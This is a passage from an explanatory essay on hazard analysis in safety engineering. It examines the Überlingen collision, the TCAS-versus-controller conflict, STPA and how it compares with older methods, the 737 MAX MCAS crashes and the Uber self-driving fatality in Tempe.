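BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS showed no sign of a malfunction, and its designers intended the orders it gave the two crews to move the aircraft apart. The danger arose because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. This could not happen when the controller was the only source of orders, so it is a new hazard. The absent colleague and the missing alert would have been older safeguards against a controller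 overlooking a conflict. Without them, the new hazard was more likely, because TCAS issues orders only when the usual separation has broken down.

If a crew did the opposite of what TCAS instructed, the system could reverse its instructions, but only under conditions that its designers had set to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust it less. One condition was that the aircraft that would now be told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. The two jets never met this condition because they descended at almost the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other in height.

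### Why the warning from Japan came too late

In October 1998, before either event, Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities published training guidance stating that a pilot who receives conflicting orders from a controller and TCAS should follow TCAS. But this guidance had no legal force for the two aircraft at Überlingen, which came from Russia and Bahrain.

The rules that did apply were less clear. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, left pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. It warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS order, but in an annex that deals mainly with technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller had priority. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order but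 also ranked following the controller's instructions among the most important ways to avoid a collision, so a crew with a few seconds to decide could find support in it for either choice.

The near-collision in Japan exposed the problem, and the trade publication FlightGlobal soon pointed out that other pilots could face the same situation. Officials responded more slowly. According to The Japan Times' *JAL near-collision report released* (2001), Japanese investigators issued an interim report in June 2001 recommending that their government review communication between pilots and controllers, improve controllers' training, and study how pilots react to collision warnings. None of these measures would have established which order a foreign crew should follow. Japan Airlines changed its procedures to give TCAS priority, but this applied only to its own pilots.

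The investigators published their final report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. Fullbrook reports that they then planned to urge ICAO to give TCAS orders priority over controllers' orders. Waiting for a full investigation is normal and helps investigators avoid blaming the wrong cause. But they had known since the interim report that one crew had manoeuvred against TCAS, and an interim instruction to all airlines could have dealt with that before they finished studying why.

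### What changed afterwards

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even when it contradicts a controller's instruction. ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003, and pilots must now follow a TCAS order unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

The software took longer to change. Europe required airliners to have TCAS version 7.1 by December 2015. This version can reverse its instructions when two aircraft are within 100 feet of each other in height and both are climbing or both are descending, as the two aircraft at Überlingen were.

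BFU also recommended that Zurich have at least two controllers on active duty at all times, a clear indication at the workstation when the conflict alert is unavailable, and phones that switch automatically to the backup system. It asked ICAO to develop a way of sending TCAS orders to controllers automatically. The new rule requires pilots to follow the TCAS order, but a controller who doesn't know about that order can still contradict it, so the protection still depends on crews ignoring a controller whom they otherwise obey.

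### Studying work that does not yet exist

TCAS was already in service when the conflict over Japan occurred. Finding such problems costs less while a system is still on paper, but at that stage nobody has done the new job and there are no incidents to study. Dekker and Woods's *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999) calls this the problem of studying an "envisioned world". Evidence from current work may not apply to the new system. If researchers wait until the system exists, they can observe it properly, but its designers then have less freedom to change it.

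Researchers were studying a proposal called free flight, in which pilots would choose their own routes and take more responsibility for keeping their distance from other aircraft. Controllers would no longer direct every flight and would step in only when something went wrong, an arrangement known as management by exception. Supporters expected free flight to increase capacity and reduce routine work.

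To test this, Dekker and Woods used "future incidents". Controllers, pilots and other specialists helped them devise problems that could occur in any generation of air traffic system, such as a radio failure, a thunderstorm or a loss of cabin pressure. They then recruited different people to deal with these problems: four working controllers with an average of almost 14 years' experience, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher. The participants prepared with mock pages from future handbooks, based on the published proposal. They gathered around a static picture of a future radar screen and were briefed as if at a shift handover. The researchers introduced the problem, asked the group to solve it under the new rules, and recorded the discussion.

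In one incident, two streams of traffic were about to cross when an aircraft lost its radio. It had just reported that it was starting to climb, and its height reporting had failed too. The participants could not agree on where it would go. One expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport, while another thought it would fly to its planned approach point and wait there. They considered several ways to intervene:

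| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all the incoming aircraft | The controller would suddenly have too many to handle |
| Have every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance | The messages would overwhelm a controller who was already busy |
| Take control of only the leading aircraft | Nobody would know what the uncontrolled aircraft behind them would do |
| Warn everyone about the silent aircraft | The controller did not know what it would do, so the warning would be of little use |

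The group reached no agreement. One controller finally suggested that the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their collision avoidance displays, but the equipment of the time might not have shown it. According to the Tupolev's manual, its TCAS did not display aircraft above 18,000 feet that were not reporting their height, and the silent aircraft had last reported 33,000 feet. Free flight might have come with better displays, but the controllers were relying on a fallback that the same equipment failure could have disabled.

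Dekker and Woods concluded that management by exception puts the controller in a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong, and must restrict many aircraft because it isn't clear which ones the problem will affect. A controller who waits has better evidence but less time, and can give detailed instructions to only a few aircraft while the others continue to manage themselves. An automatic alarm doesn't remove the problem, because its designers still have to choose a threshold, and typically choose one that triggers the alarm too early or too late. Dekker and Woods proposed that the machine should instead show when it is having more difficulty, so that the controller can look into the problem before having to take over.

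They also expected controllers to have trouble learning from experience. If a controller steps in early and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the intervention was necessary. Controllers may then start waiting longer, until a close call makes them cautious again.

The study has clear limits. Dekker and Woods had six people discuss a static picture with no time limit so that the group would explore as many possibilities as it could. The results can show that a hazard pathway is plausible and explain why skilled people might struggle with it, but not how often it would occur or how often controllers would fail to recover, so they provide no figures for the annual harm formula. The researchers also chose the incidents, and the study would miss any pathway that none of them thought of.

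Dekker and Woods argued that training and experience could not remove the double bind. Their reasoning is persuasive, but a few sessions with people new to the job cannot show how well controllers would cope after years of practice. Nobody has been able to test this, because controllers are still responsible for keeping airliners apart.

Even so, a similar exercise could have exposed the conflict between TCAS and controllers. It would have needed only a crew, someone playing the controller, and an instruction to descend a few seconds before a TCAS order to climb. The 757's pilots had practised TCAS manoeuvres in a simulator, but their training scenarios, which the BFU described as typical of the industry, never included a controller giving the opposite order. The Tupolev's pilots had no simulator training with TCAS at all.

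## 2004 to 2021: Hazard analysis based on control

A fault tree describes the Überlingen collision poorly, because TCAS issued the orders its designers intended and the 757's crew obeyed them. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who co-wrote the Therac-25 study, argued that accidents like this call for a different theory. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. People and machines give commands that should keep a system within safe limits, and an accident happens when those commands are inadequate. A broken part can make them inadequate, but the *STPA Handbook* points out that components can also interact unsafely when none of them has failed. From 2004, Leveson developed STPA to look for such problems in advance.

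In this theory, a controller is any person or machine that gives commands. It chooses commands using a process model, which represents the current state of whatever it controls, the desired state, and the ways the current state can change into the desired one. A person's process model is usually called a mental model. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) gives the example of spacecraft software that wrongly registers a landing and shuts off the descent engines.

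Thomas also discusses the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Workers reported a successful pressure test when oil was already seeping into the well. They had followed the required procedure but did not know that earlier tests had clogged a pipe, which made a key instrument reading invalid. An analyst could call the clogged pipe a failure and put it in a fault tree, but would then probably look for ways to prevent clogs. Thomas argues that the crew also needed equipment to detect a clog and a procedure that used it.

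Fault trees can include human misunderstandings if the analyst thinks of them. Thomas reproduces part of a fault tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system. This part covers a controller who gets no conflict alert and one who dismisses the alert as false, but omits a controller who fails to notice an alert on the screen.

### The four steps on a train door

Thomas demonstrates STPA on a computer that opens and closes train doors. His example has no staff, so suppose an attendant stands by the door and has a button that stops it from closing and a handle that opens it in an emergency.

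The analyst first defines the losses and hazards. Someone could fall out of the train, be hit by a closing door, or be trapped inside during an emergency. Three hazards can lead to these losses:

- H-1: the door closes on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: the door opens while the train is moving or is not lined up with a platform.
- H-3: people cannot get out in an emergency.

This list determines what the rest of the analysis covers. A door that stays shut at an ordinary stop is a nuisance but creates none of the three hazards, so Thomas marks it as not hazardous.

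The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The computer can command the door to open, close, stop opening or stop closing. Sensors report the door's position and any obstruction. Other inputs give the train's motion, the train's position and any emergency signal. The attendant can use the button and the handle, and gets information by watching the doorway and listening to passengers.

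Third, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions by asking, for each command, whether a controller could create a hazard by withholding it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late. The answer depends on the context, since opening a door is safe at a platform but dangerous between stations. Thomas therefore writes each unsafe control action in four parts: the controller, whether it gives or withholds the command, the command, and the context. Two examples are "the computer gives the close command while a person is in the doorway" and "the attendant does not press stop while the door is closing on a person".

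The number of contexts grows quickly. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* list five things the door computer must track. Four have three possible values and one has four, which makes 324 combinations for each command, although many of them don't affect safety.

The last step is to find scenarios that would cause each unsafe control action. The computer might close the door on someone because a sensor has failed, because its signal is late or corrupted, or because the designers never provided a signal for that situation. For example, the sensor may be unable to detect a thin bag strap. The attendant might not press stop because a crowd blocks the view, or because the sensor has worked so well for years that the attendant has stopped looking.

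Now suppose the railway removes the attendant and leaves the emergency handle for passengers to use.

| Part of the analysis | With the attendant | Without the attendant |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | As listed above | The same |
| Who can command the door | Computer, attendant | Computer, passengers |
| Information about the doorway | Sensor, attendant's eyes and ears | Sensor |
| Door closes on a person (H-1) | Computer commands it to close and attendant does not press stop | Computer commands it to close |
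| Door opens between stations (H-2) | Computer commands it to open, or attendant pulls the handle | Computer commands it to open, or a passenger pulls the handle |
| No way out in an emergency (H-3) | Computer does not open the door and attendant does not pull the handle | Computer does not open the door and no passenger finds or understands the handle |
| Example of a scenario for H-1 | Sensor misses a strap and a crowd blocks the attendant's view | Sensor misses a strap |

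The losses and hazards stay the same, which makes the two designs easy to compare. The most important change is that a single mistake can now cause H-1, an old hazard that has lost its barrier. The passengers' handle also creates a new pathway to H-2, because a frightened, untrained passenger may pull it while the train is moving.

The attendant's possible mistakes with the stop button disappear from the analysis, so an engineer who judged safety by counting unsafe control actions could conclude that the door had become safer. The slides also list "unknown" as a possible value for an obstruction. Designers could previously leave that case to the attendant, but now they must decide whether the computer should wait or close the door.

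The comparison reveals the lost barrier only because the diagram includes the attendant's view of the doorway. An analyst who drew the diagram from a rulebook could miss undocumented work like that of Helsinki's metro drivers, and the analysis would then show no loss from removing the person. An analyst who considers one command at a time can also miss conflicts between two controllers, such as those at Überlingen. Researchers later extended STPA to examine combinations of commands.

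### Comparisons with older methods

STPA has spread well beyond transport. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to the most advanced AI systems. The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is weaker than its popularity might suggest.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) points out that much of the early evidence on STPA came from people who had helped to develop it. In one case it cites, the developers analysed a procedure for changing altitude over oceans and identified 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents.

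Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, describes two military examples from her own group's work. The official assessment of a Black Hawk helicopter upgrade rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. The STPA team found realistic ways for it to happen, some involving design errors that backup hardware would not prevent. In the second example, the operators of a new naval vessel ignored the STPA results, and within two months the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine. Leveson writes that the accident "sounds like one" of the scenarios in the analysis. The similarity is suggestive, but a long list of scenarios is likely to include something similar to any given accident. In both examples, Leveson's side also judged its own results against the official ones.

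Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran a fairer test. They divided 21 students, who did not know the hypotheses, into three groups. Each group used fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and STPA once each, on a different system each time, to find software safety requirements. The systems were a train door, anti-lock brakes and TCAS.

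| Average over the three systems | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements found | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA found the most requirements and took the longest. But each average comes from only three group sessions, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, so either no two methods found the same requirement, which seems unlikely, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. If they counted duplicates separately, the figures measure how much each method produced, including any overlap. The paper does not describe any attempt to hide the method from whoever did the counting.

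Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes automatically. One of them had already applied STPA. Another, with long experience of software testing, applied FMEA without looking at the STPA results. The analysts found 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA, and estimated that the two methods took about the same time. Thirteen FMEA hazards matched eleven from STPA, because two of the STPA hazards each covered two from FMEA. That leaves eight found only with FMEA and eleven found only with STPA. (The paper's text gives nine for STPA, but its list of matches leaves eleven.) STPA gave more detailed causes.

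Neither analyst found any hazard that the team classified as human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involved little human input. But the driver has to respond to the warning, and pressing the brake during automatic braking turns the system off for that emergency, so a driver who brakes too gently could lose the automatic braking. Analysts can use STPA to find this problem, but they still have to treat the driver as a controller whose process model may be wrong.

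There is less evidence on HAZOP. Teikari, of the Finnish research centre VTT, reviewed methods for analysing nuclear control systems, including HAZOP, fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Teikari reports that STPA has found faults in some systems that traditional methods missed. But the review relies on case examples, so it cannot show whether an STPA team would do better than an equally skilled HAZOP team on the same plant.

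None of these studies had two teams apply STPA independently to the same system, so they cannot show whether different teams get the same results. The method's developers have treated repeatability as a problem. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023) proposes a more formal way to find scenarios, intended to make results more repeatable and less dependent on the analyst.

A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in the discussion *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, agreed that the traditional methods were inadequate, partly because analysts cannot reliably check whether an FMEA or fault tree is complete. But the contributor thought engineers could fix this by gradually improving the old methods, without adopting a new theory of accidents. The car study gives some support to a more modest version of this view, since using both methods uncovered more hazards than using either alone.

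### Ranking the results

STPA has no step for ranking hazards. In FMEA, the analyst multiplies scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection to get a priority number. In the car study, the STPA analyst rated severity but called 16 of the 22 hazards "catastrophic", which gives a manager little help in choosing a few to fix. The FMEA numbers also had problems. An attack that fed false measurements to the car scored only 15 out of 125, despite the highest possible severity, because the analyst had guessed that an attack was very unlikely.

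Without a ranking, STPA cannot show that a known hazard has become dominant. In the crane example, a careful analysis of either design would list the operator's failure to stop the load when someone steps under it. But comparing the two analyses would not show that this hazard had grown from 9% of the harm to 83%.

STPA's developers deliberately left out probabilities. Thomas argues that engineers should fix known software errors instead of estimating how often they will occur, and that they have no data on unknown ones. He also objects to treating human behaviour as random. Before the Texas City refinery explosion in 2005, operators bypassed the standard venting system because supervisors encouraged a shortcut that saved time and had worked before. Anyone who knew this could have predicted the bypass. Leveson adds that official assessments often assume that crews will notice a problem and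 respond correctly, which makes accidents look less likely than they are.

Even estimates for hardware can be badly wrong. Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, give the example of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. Boeing predicted 10 million flight hours between battery failures, but two battery fires occurred within 52,000 hours.

Gregorian and Yoo, two US military officers, developed Leveson's suggestion of ranking hazards by the strength of the available controls in an MIT master's thesis that she supervised. They kept the risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood, but replaced likelihood with a score for how well the designers had dealt with each scenario.

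| Protection | Points |
|---|---|
| A design change that makes the cause less common | 3 |
| Detection of the problem, followed by an automatic or human response | 2 |
| Training and procedures | 1 |

Each kind of protection counts once, so the maximum is 6. Scenarios the designers have eliminated go in a separate category. The analysts also estimate how severe the outcome would be with each protection on its own, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible), then average these estimates and round down.

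Gregorian and Yoo tried this on an imaginary military helicopter that could fly with or without a crew. They judged that their proposed protections would eliminate 30 of 67 scenarios. They scored the others from 1 to 6, which would help a manager decide which to address first. Some of the eliminations look optimistic. Gregorian and Yoo count an incapacitated pilot as eliminated if the aircraft can monitor the pilot's health, fly itself and accept remote control. But the monitor could miss a sick pilot, or mistake a healthy pilot for a sick one and take control away. Gregorian and Yoo do recommend repeating the STPA after adding protections, because the additions can create new hazards.

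A more basic problem is that removing the attendant from the train door does not change the door's row in the matrix. A sensor that detects a person and reopens the door earns 2 points on its own. If the attendant counts as training and procedures, the total rises to 3, but the matrix puts scores of 2 and 3 in the same row. If the attendant counts as detection and response, the total stays at 2, because the sensor has already earned those points.

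Averaging the severities can even make a scenario look safer after designers remove protections. In one scenario, a helicopter pilot misunderstands the state of the flight controls. The proposed protections are a warning system, an emergency system that acts if the pilot does not, and training. Together they score 3 points, and their severity figures of 4, 3 and 2 average 3, or "marginal". With only the warning system, the score falls to 2, which is in the same row, but the severity improves to 4, or "negligible". On the standard US military matrix, the equivalent change would be from medium to low risk.

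Gregorian and Yoo acknowledge that people could manipulate the scores, and recommend that different people rate effectiveness and severity. They chose the point scale because it is easy to use. They did not compare their matrix with another method on the same aircraft. The matrix may still be useful early in a design, when there are few data, for finding scenarios in which training is the only protection, but it is not a reliable way to compare a system before and after a person leaves.

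Some organisations will still require probabilities. The US military's safety standard defines risk as a combination of severity and probability, and Gregorian and Yoo provide a conversion for users who want to keep probability. A score of 6, for example, becomes "improbable". But this only relabels the score, so two hazards with the same protections would get the same label even if one arose every day and the other once a century.

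Suppose passengers obstruct the closing train door 5,000 times a year, the sensor misses one obstruction in 1,000, and the attendant catches 90% of those it misses. The door would then close on someone once every two years with the attendant and five times a year without. STPA helps the analyst identify which figures to look for, and the railway can collect some of them before it removes the attendants, such as how often they press stop when the sensor reports a clear doorway.

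This won't work for rare software faults or flawed requirements, which nobody can count in advance. Thomas argues that giving a probability for a flawed requirement only shows that the engineers have not finished their work. That may be so, but the railway still has to decide whether to run the train. The analyst can give a range for the unknown figure and check whether the same hazard ranks highest throughout that range.

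## 2016 to 2019: Designs that relied on a quick human response

Before removing its attendants, the railway in the train-door example could count how often they step in. In two designs that led to deaths in 2018 and 2019, engineers assumed that a person would step in within seconds, but did not establish how reliably real users would do so. The designs were a new flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona.

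### An old sensor fault with a new effect

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose up. Boeing's remedies included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Indonesia's official account of the first of two crashes, MCAS helped the aircraft meet the rules on handling near a stall. It also kept the handling so close to the previous model's that pilots needed no new simulator training.

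The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing knew the sensors could fail. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, it had recorded 25 false or genuine activations of the 737's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Sensor faults caused most of them. A bad sensor could produce false warnings and readings on earlier 737s, but on the MAX it could also cause MCAS to push the nose down.

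Boeing also had to disable a protection while MCAS was operating. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts any electric command that moves the stabiliser nose-down. Without this cut-off, pulling back, a pilot's first instinct, did not stop the movement.

### How the hazard got a mild rating

US certification practice sorts failures into four classes: minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might add to the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. Boeing had to do FMEA and fault tree analysis only for hazardous and catastrophic failures, so it did neither for this one.

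The rating also determined whether a single sensor was good enough. A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one no more than once in 10 million. Based on a single failure, KNKT estimated that the MAX's sensors had failed about once in a million flight hours by the time of the first crash. That rate is within the limit for a major failure but ten times the limit for a hazardous one. Boeing's longer record shows one stick-shaker event per 9.6 million flight hours, almost exactly the limit for a hazardous failure.

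The choice between "major" and "hazardous" depended in turn on what pilots would do. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, sets out four of Boeing's assumptions:

- Pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
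- Pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls.
- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing also followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. KNKT points out that the required probability analysis left out human error, even though manufacturers often rely on the crew to handle failures. This omission sets the probability of failed recovery to zero in the formula for annual harm.

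Boeing's reasoning was circular. It rated the failure as only major because it expected pilots to cope, and that rating meant it did not have to analyze the failure further. KNKT, the Indonesian accident investigator, argues that a failure modes and effects analysis would have exposed the dependence on one sensor. It probably would have, but an analyst who still trusted the pilots to respond could have recorded the weakness and accepted it.

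### What the pilots faced

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air engineer in Bali replaced a sensor on a 737 MAX. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On the next flight, the stick shaker started at take-off and continued for 96 minutes. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.

The crew pulled back on the column within two or three seconds, much as Boeing had assumed. But it took them 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations to identify the problem and cut the power to the stabiliser's electric motor. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped by telling the captain that the aircraft was diving. The captain did not mention the stick shaker or the use of the cut-off switches in the maintenance log. Like the blown fuses on the Therac-20, the successful recovery hid the danger from the next people to use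 the machine.

A different crew took off from Jakarta the next morning with the same bad sensor. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The force needed on the column rose above 100 pounds, exceeding the certification limit of 75. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

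Boeing expected pilots to correct an MCAS activation by moving the stabiliser back with a switch on the control wheel. This stopped MCAS but also reset it, so it activated again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. If MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot takes back only 2 each time, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of position after five rounds, the same as after one uncorrected activation. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed pilots would correct each one.

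The crew also had to work out what was wrong. In Boeing's simulator tests, the stabiliser moved without any of the other effects of a faulty sensor. In the real aircraft, the faulty sensor set off the stick shaker and produced warnings that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not considered how these alerts might affect the pilots' choice of procedure.

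The pilots had memorised a procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser, which moves continuously, but this stabiliser kept stopping. The noise of the stick shaker may have covered the sound of the wheel that turns when the stabiliser moves. The previous model had a message that told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on this aircraft. The pilots' manual and training did not describe MCAS.

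### The change that should have reopened the analysis

Boeing originally limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In March 2016 it decided that MCAS also had to work at low speeds, and it later raised the limit at those speeds to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move at most 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations were now enough to move it all the way.

The increase also meant that an activation could still be under way when the pilot was due to respond, after three seconds. KNKT gives a movement of 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees a second. At that rate, an activation ended after about two seconds under the old limit but could continue for more than nine under the new one.

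The two investigations differ on how Boeing dealt with this. NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a moving simulator after the change and kept the rating. KNKT found that the simulator tests never let the stabiliser move the full 2.5 degrees. Both findings could be true if the second evaluation used a smaller movement, but neither report confirms this.

Boeing told flight-test staff at the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about the expanded function and updated one system description. It did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the new limit. From March 2016 Boeing also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, arguing that it worked automatically and that crews would not normally encounter it, and the FAA agreed.

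Boeing could have exposed the problem without a new method of analysis by putting a false sensor reading into the simulator, allowing repeated activations of 2.5 degrees, and watching airline pilots who had never heard of MCAS. STPA would have prompted some of the right questions, such as why MCAS might command the nose down at a normal angle of attack and what the pilots would believe was happening. But the analyst would still have needed the simulator to measure how long pilots took to respond. In 2002, the FAA and industry had already warned in a joint study that methods for predicting human responses to failures needed improvement.

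After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an expanded emergency procedure that described the effects of a bad sensor. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same situation and apparently used the cut-off switches. By then the stabiliser was out of position, and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest power to the stabiliser was back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

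Better information had therefore not made recovery reliable. Of the three crews that the NTSB describes, two lost their aircraft. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are hard to reconcile with an analysis that treated pilots as almost certain to recover. Bad maintenance contributed to the first crash, and the NTSB's report did not assess how well the pilots performed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure can trigger, and that the FAA develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

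### Tempe: from two operators to one

Uber's test cars were Volvo XC90s with Uber's own self-driving system. Until autumn 2017, each car had two employees. The one in the driver's seat watched the road and was ready to take over, while the other, called an event tagger, recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, after installing a tablet that made tagging simpler. Having one employee per car allowed Uber to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

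Uber treated the change as a workload issue, and the tablet did make tagging easier. But according to NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, the tagger had also provided a second chance to notice a hazard and a reminder to the driver to do the job properly. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Uber also disabled Volvo's standard emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

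Uber's own software could brake, but if avoiding a collision required very hard braking, it first waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator during that second. If hard braking could still prevent the collision afterwards, the car braked. If not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

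Uber introduced the delay because it reasonably feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms. The delay was safe only if the operator was watching the road.

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour.

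| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object, then to bicycle |
| 2.5 | The software predicts that the "bicycle" will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The software plans to steer around an unknown object |
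| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and the one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |

Herzberg died at the scene. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely dealt with such pedestrians, and Uber trained them to do so. When Uber removed the second person from the car, it was therefore relying on the remaining operator to cover a known gap in the software.

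The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She had driven this route 73 times in self-driving mode. This was the monitoring problem that Bainbridge had described, and Uber had evidence of it from its own cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company used recordings from cameras inside the cars to catch 18 operators breaking its phone rule, but it rarely checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem.

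The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and concluded that this was probably enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Volvo simulated 20 versions of her path with its standard braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard XC90 also avoided a dummy or slowed substantially.

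These results show the combined effect of Uber switching off Volvo's braking, programming its own software to wait for the operator, and removing the colleague who had sat beside her. An analyst who examined each decision alone could have named another protection that was still in place. Under STPA, the analyst would have listed everyone and everything able to brake the car and asked when they might all fail to do so. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, so it was unclear who was responsible for such an analysis.

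By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that detected when the driver looked away. It had also removed the braking delay and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Fortune reported Uber's claim that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact in the original crash.

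### Controllability

Car makers use a formal rating, controllability, to judge how far they can rely on the driver. ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, defines it as the ability of drivers or other people involved to avoid harm when something goes wrong.

| Rating | Share of people usually able to avoid harm |
|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% |
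| C2, normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3, difficult to control | Less than 90% |

The analyst combines this with ratings for severity and for how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. Together, the ratings determine the required integrity level, from A to D, with D the strictest. A fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation gets level D if its controllability is C3, but only level B if it is C1. The engineering requirements are therefore less strict when the analyst expects the driver to be able to prevent harm.

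If a car's power steering cuts out in a bend, a driver who is already steering feels the change and turns the wheel harder. But a driver whose car has been steering itself for half an hour must first notice that the automation has stopped steering, then understand what that means, and then judge how much to steer. An analyst who keeps the old C1 rating will ask for level B when the new design may need level D. As with Boeing's "major" rating, the C1 rating depends on an assumed human response that the new design has changed.

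In a University of York doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, Monkhouse (2022) argues that automation undermines human control as a primary way to mitigate hazards. Sharing control can still make driving safer. For example, anti-lock brakes and stability control briefly override the driver's braking to help the driver keep control, but the driver is still driving while these systems act. Monkhouse asks how engineers can assure safety as the machine takes over more control.

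Her answer has three parts. The first is a model of the vehicle and a catalogue of the abilities that driving requires. These range from planning a journey to manoeuvring in traffic and controlling the car from moment to moment, and include tasks before and after the drive. The analyst works out whether the driver or the machine is responsible for each one. In a car that keeps itself in lane, for example, the machine may steer while the driver remains responsible for noticing roadworks.

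The second part bases STPA on this division of work and uses focused questions to find scenarios. For an automated lane-keeping system, Monkhouse analysed the transfer of control separately from the car's speed and path. This showed the handover to be a separate source of hazards, which a single controllability rating would have hidden. The third part is a pattern for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough.

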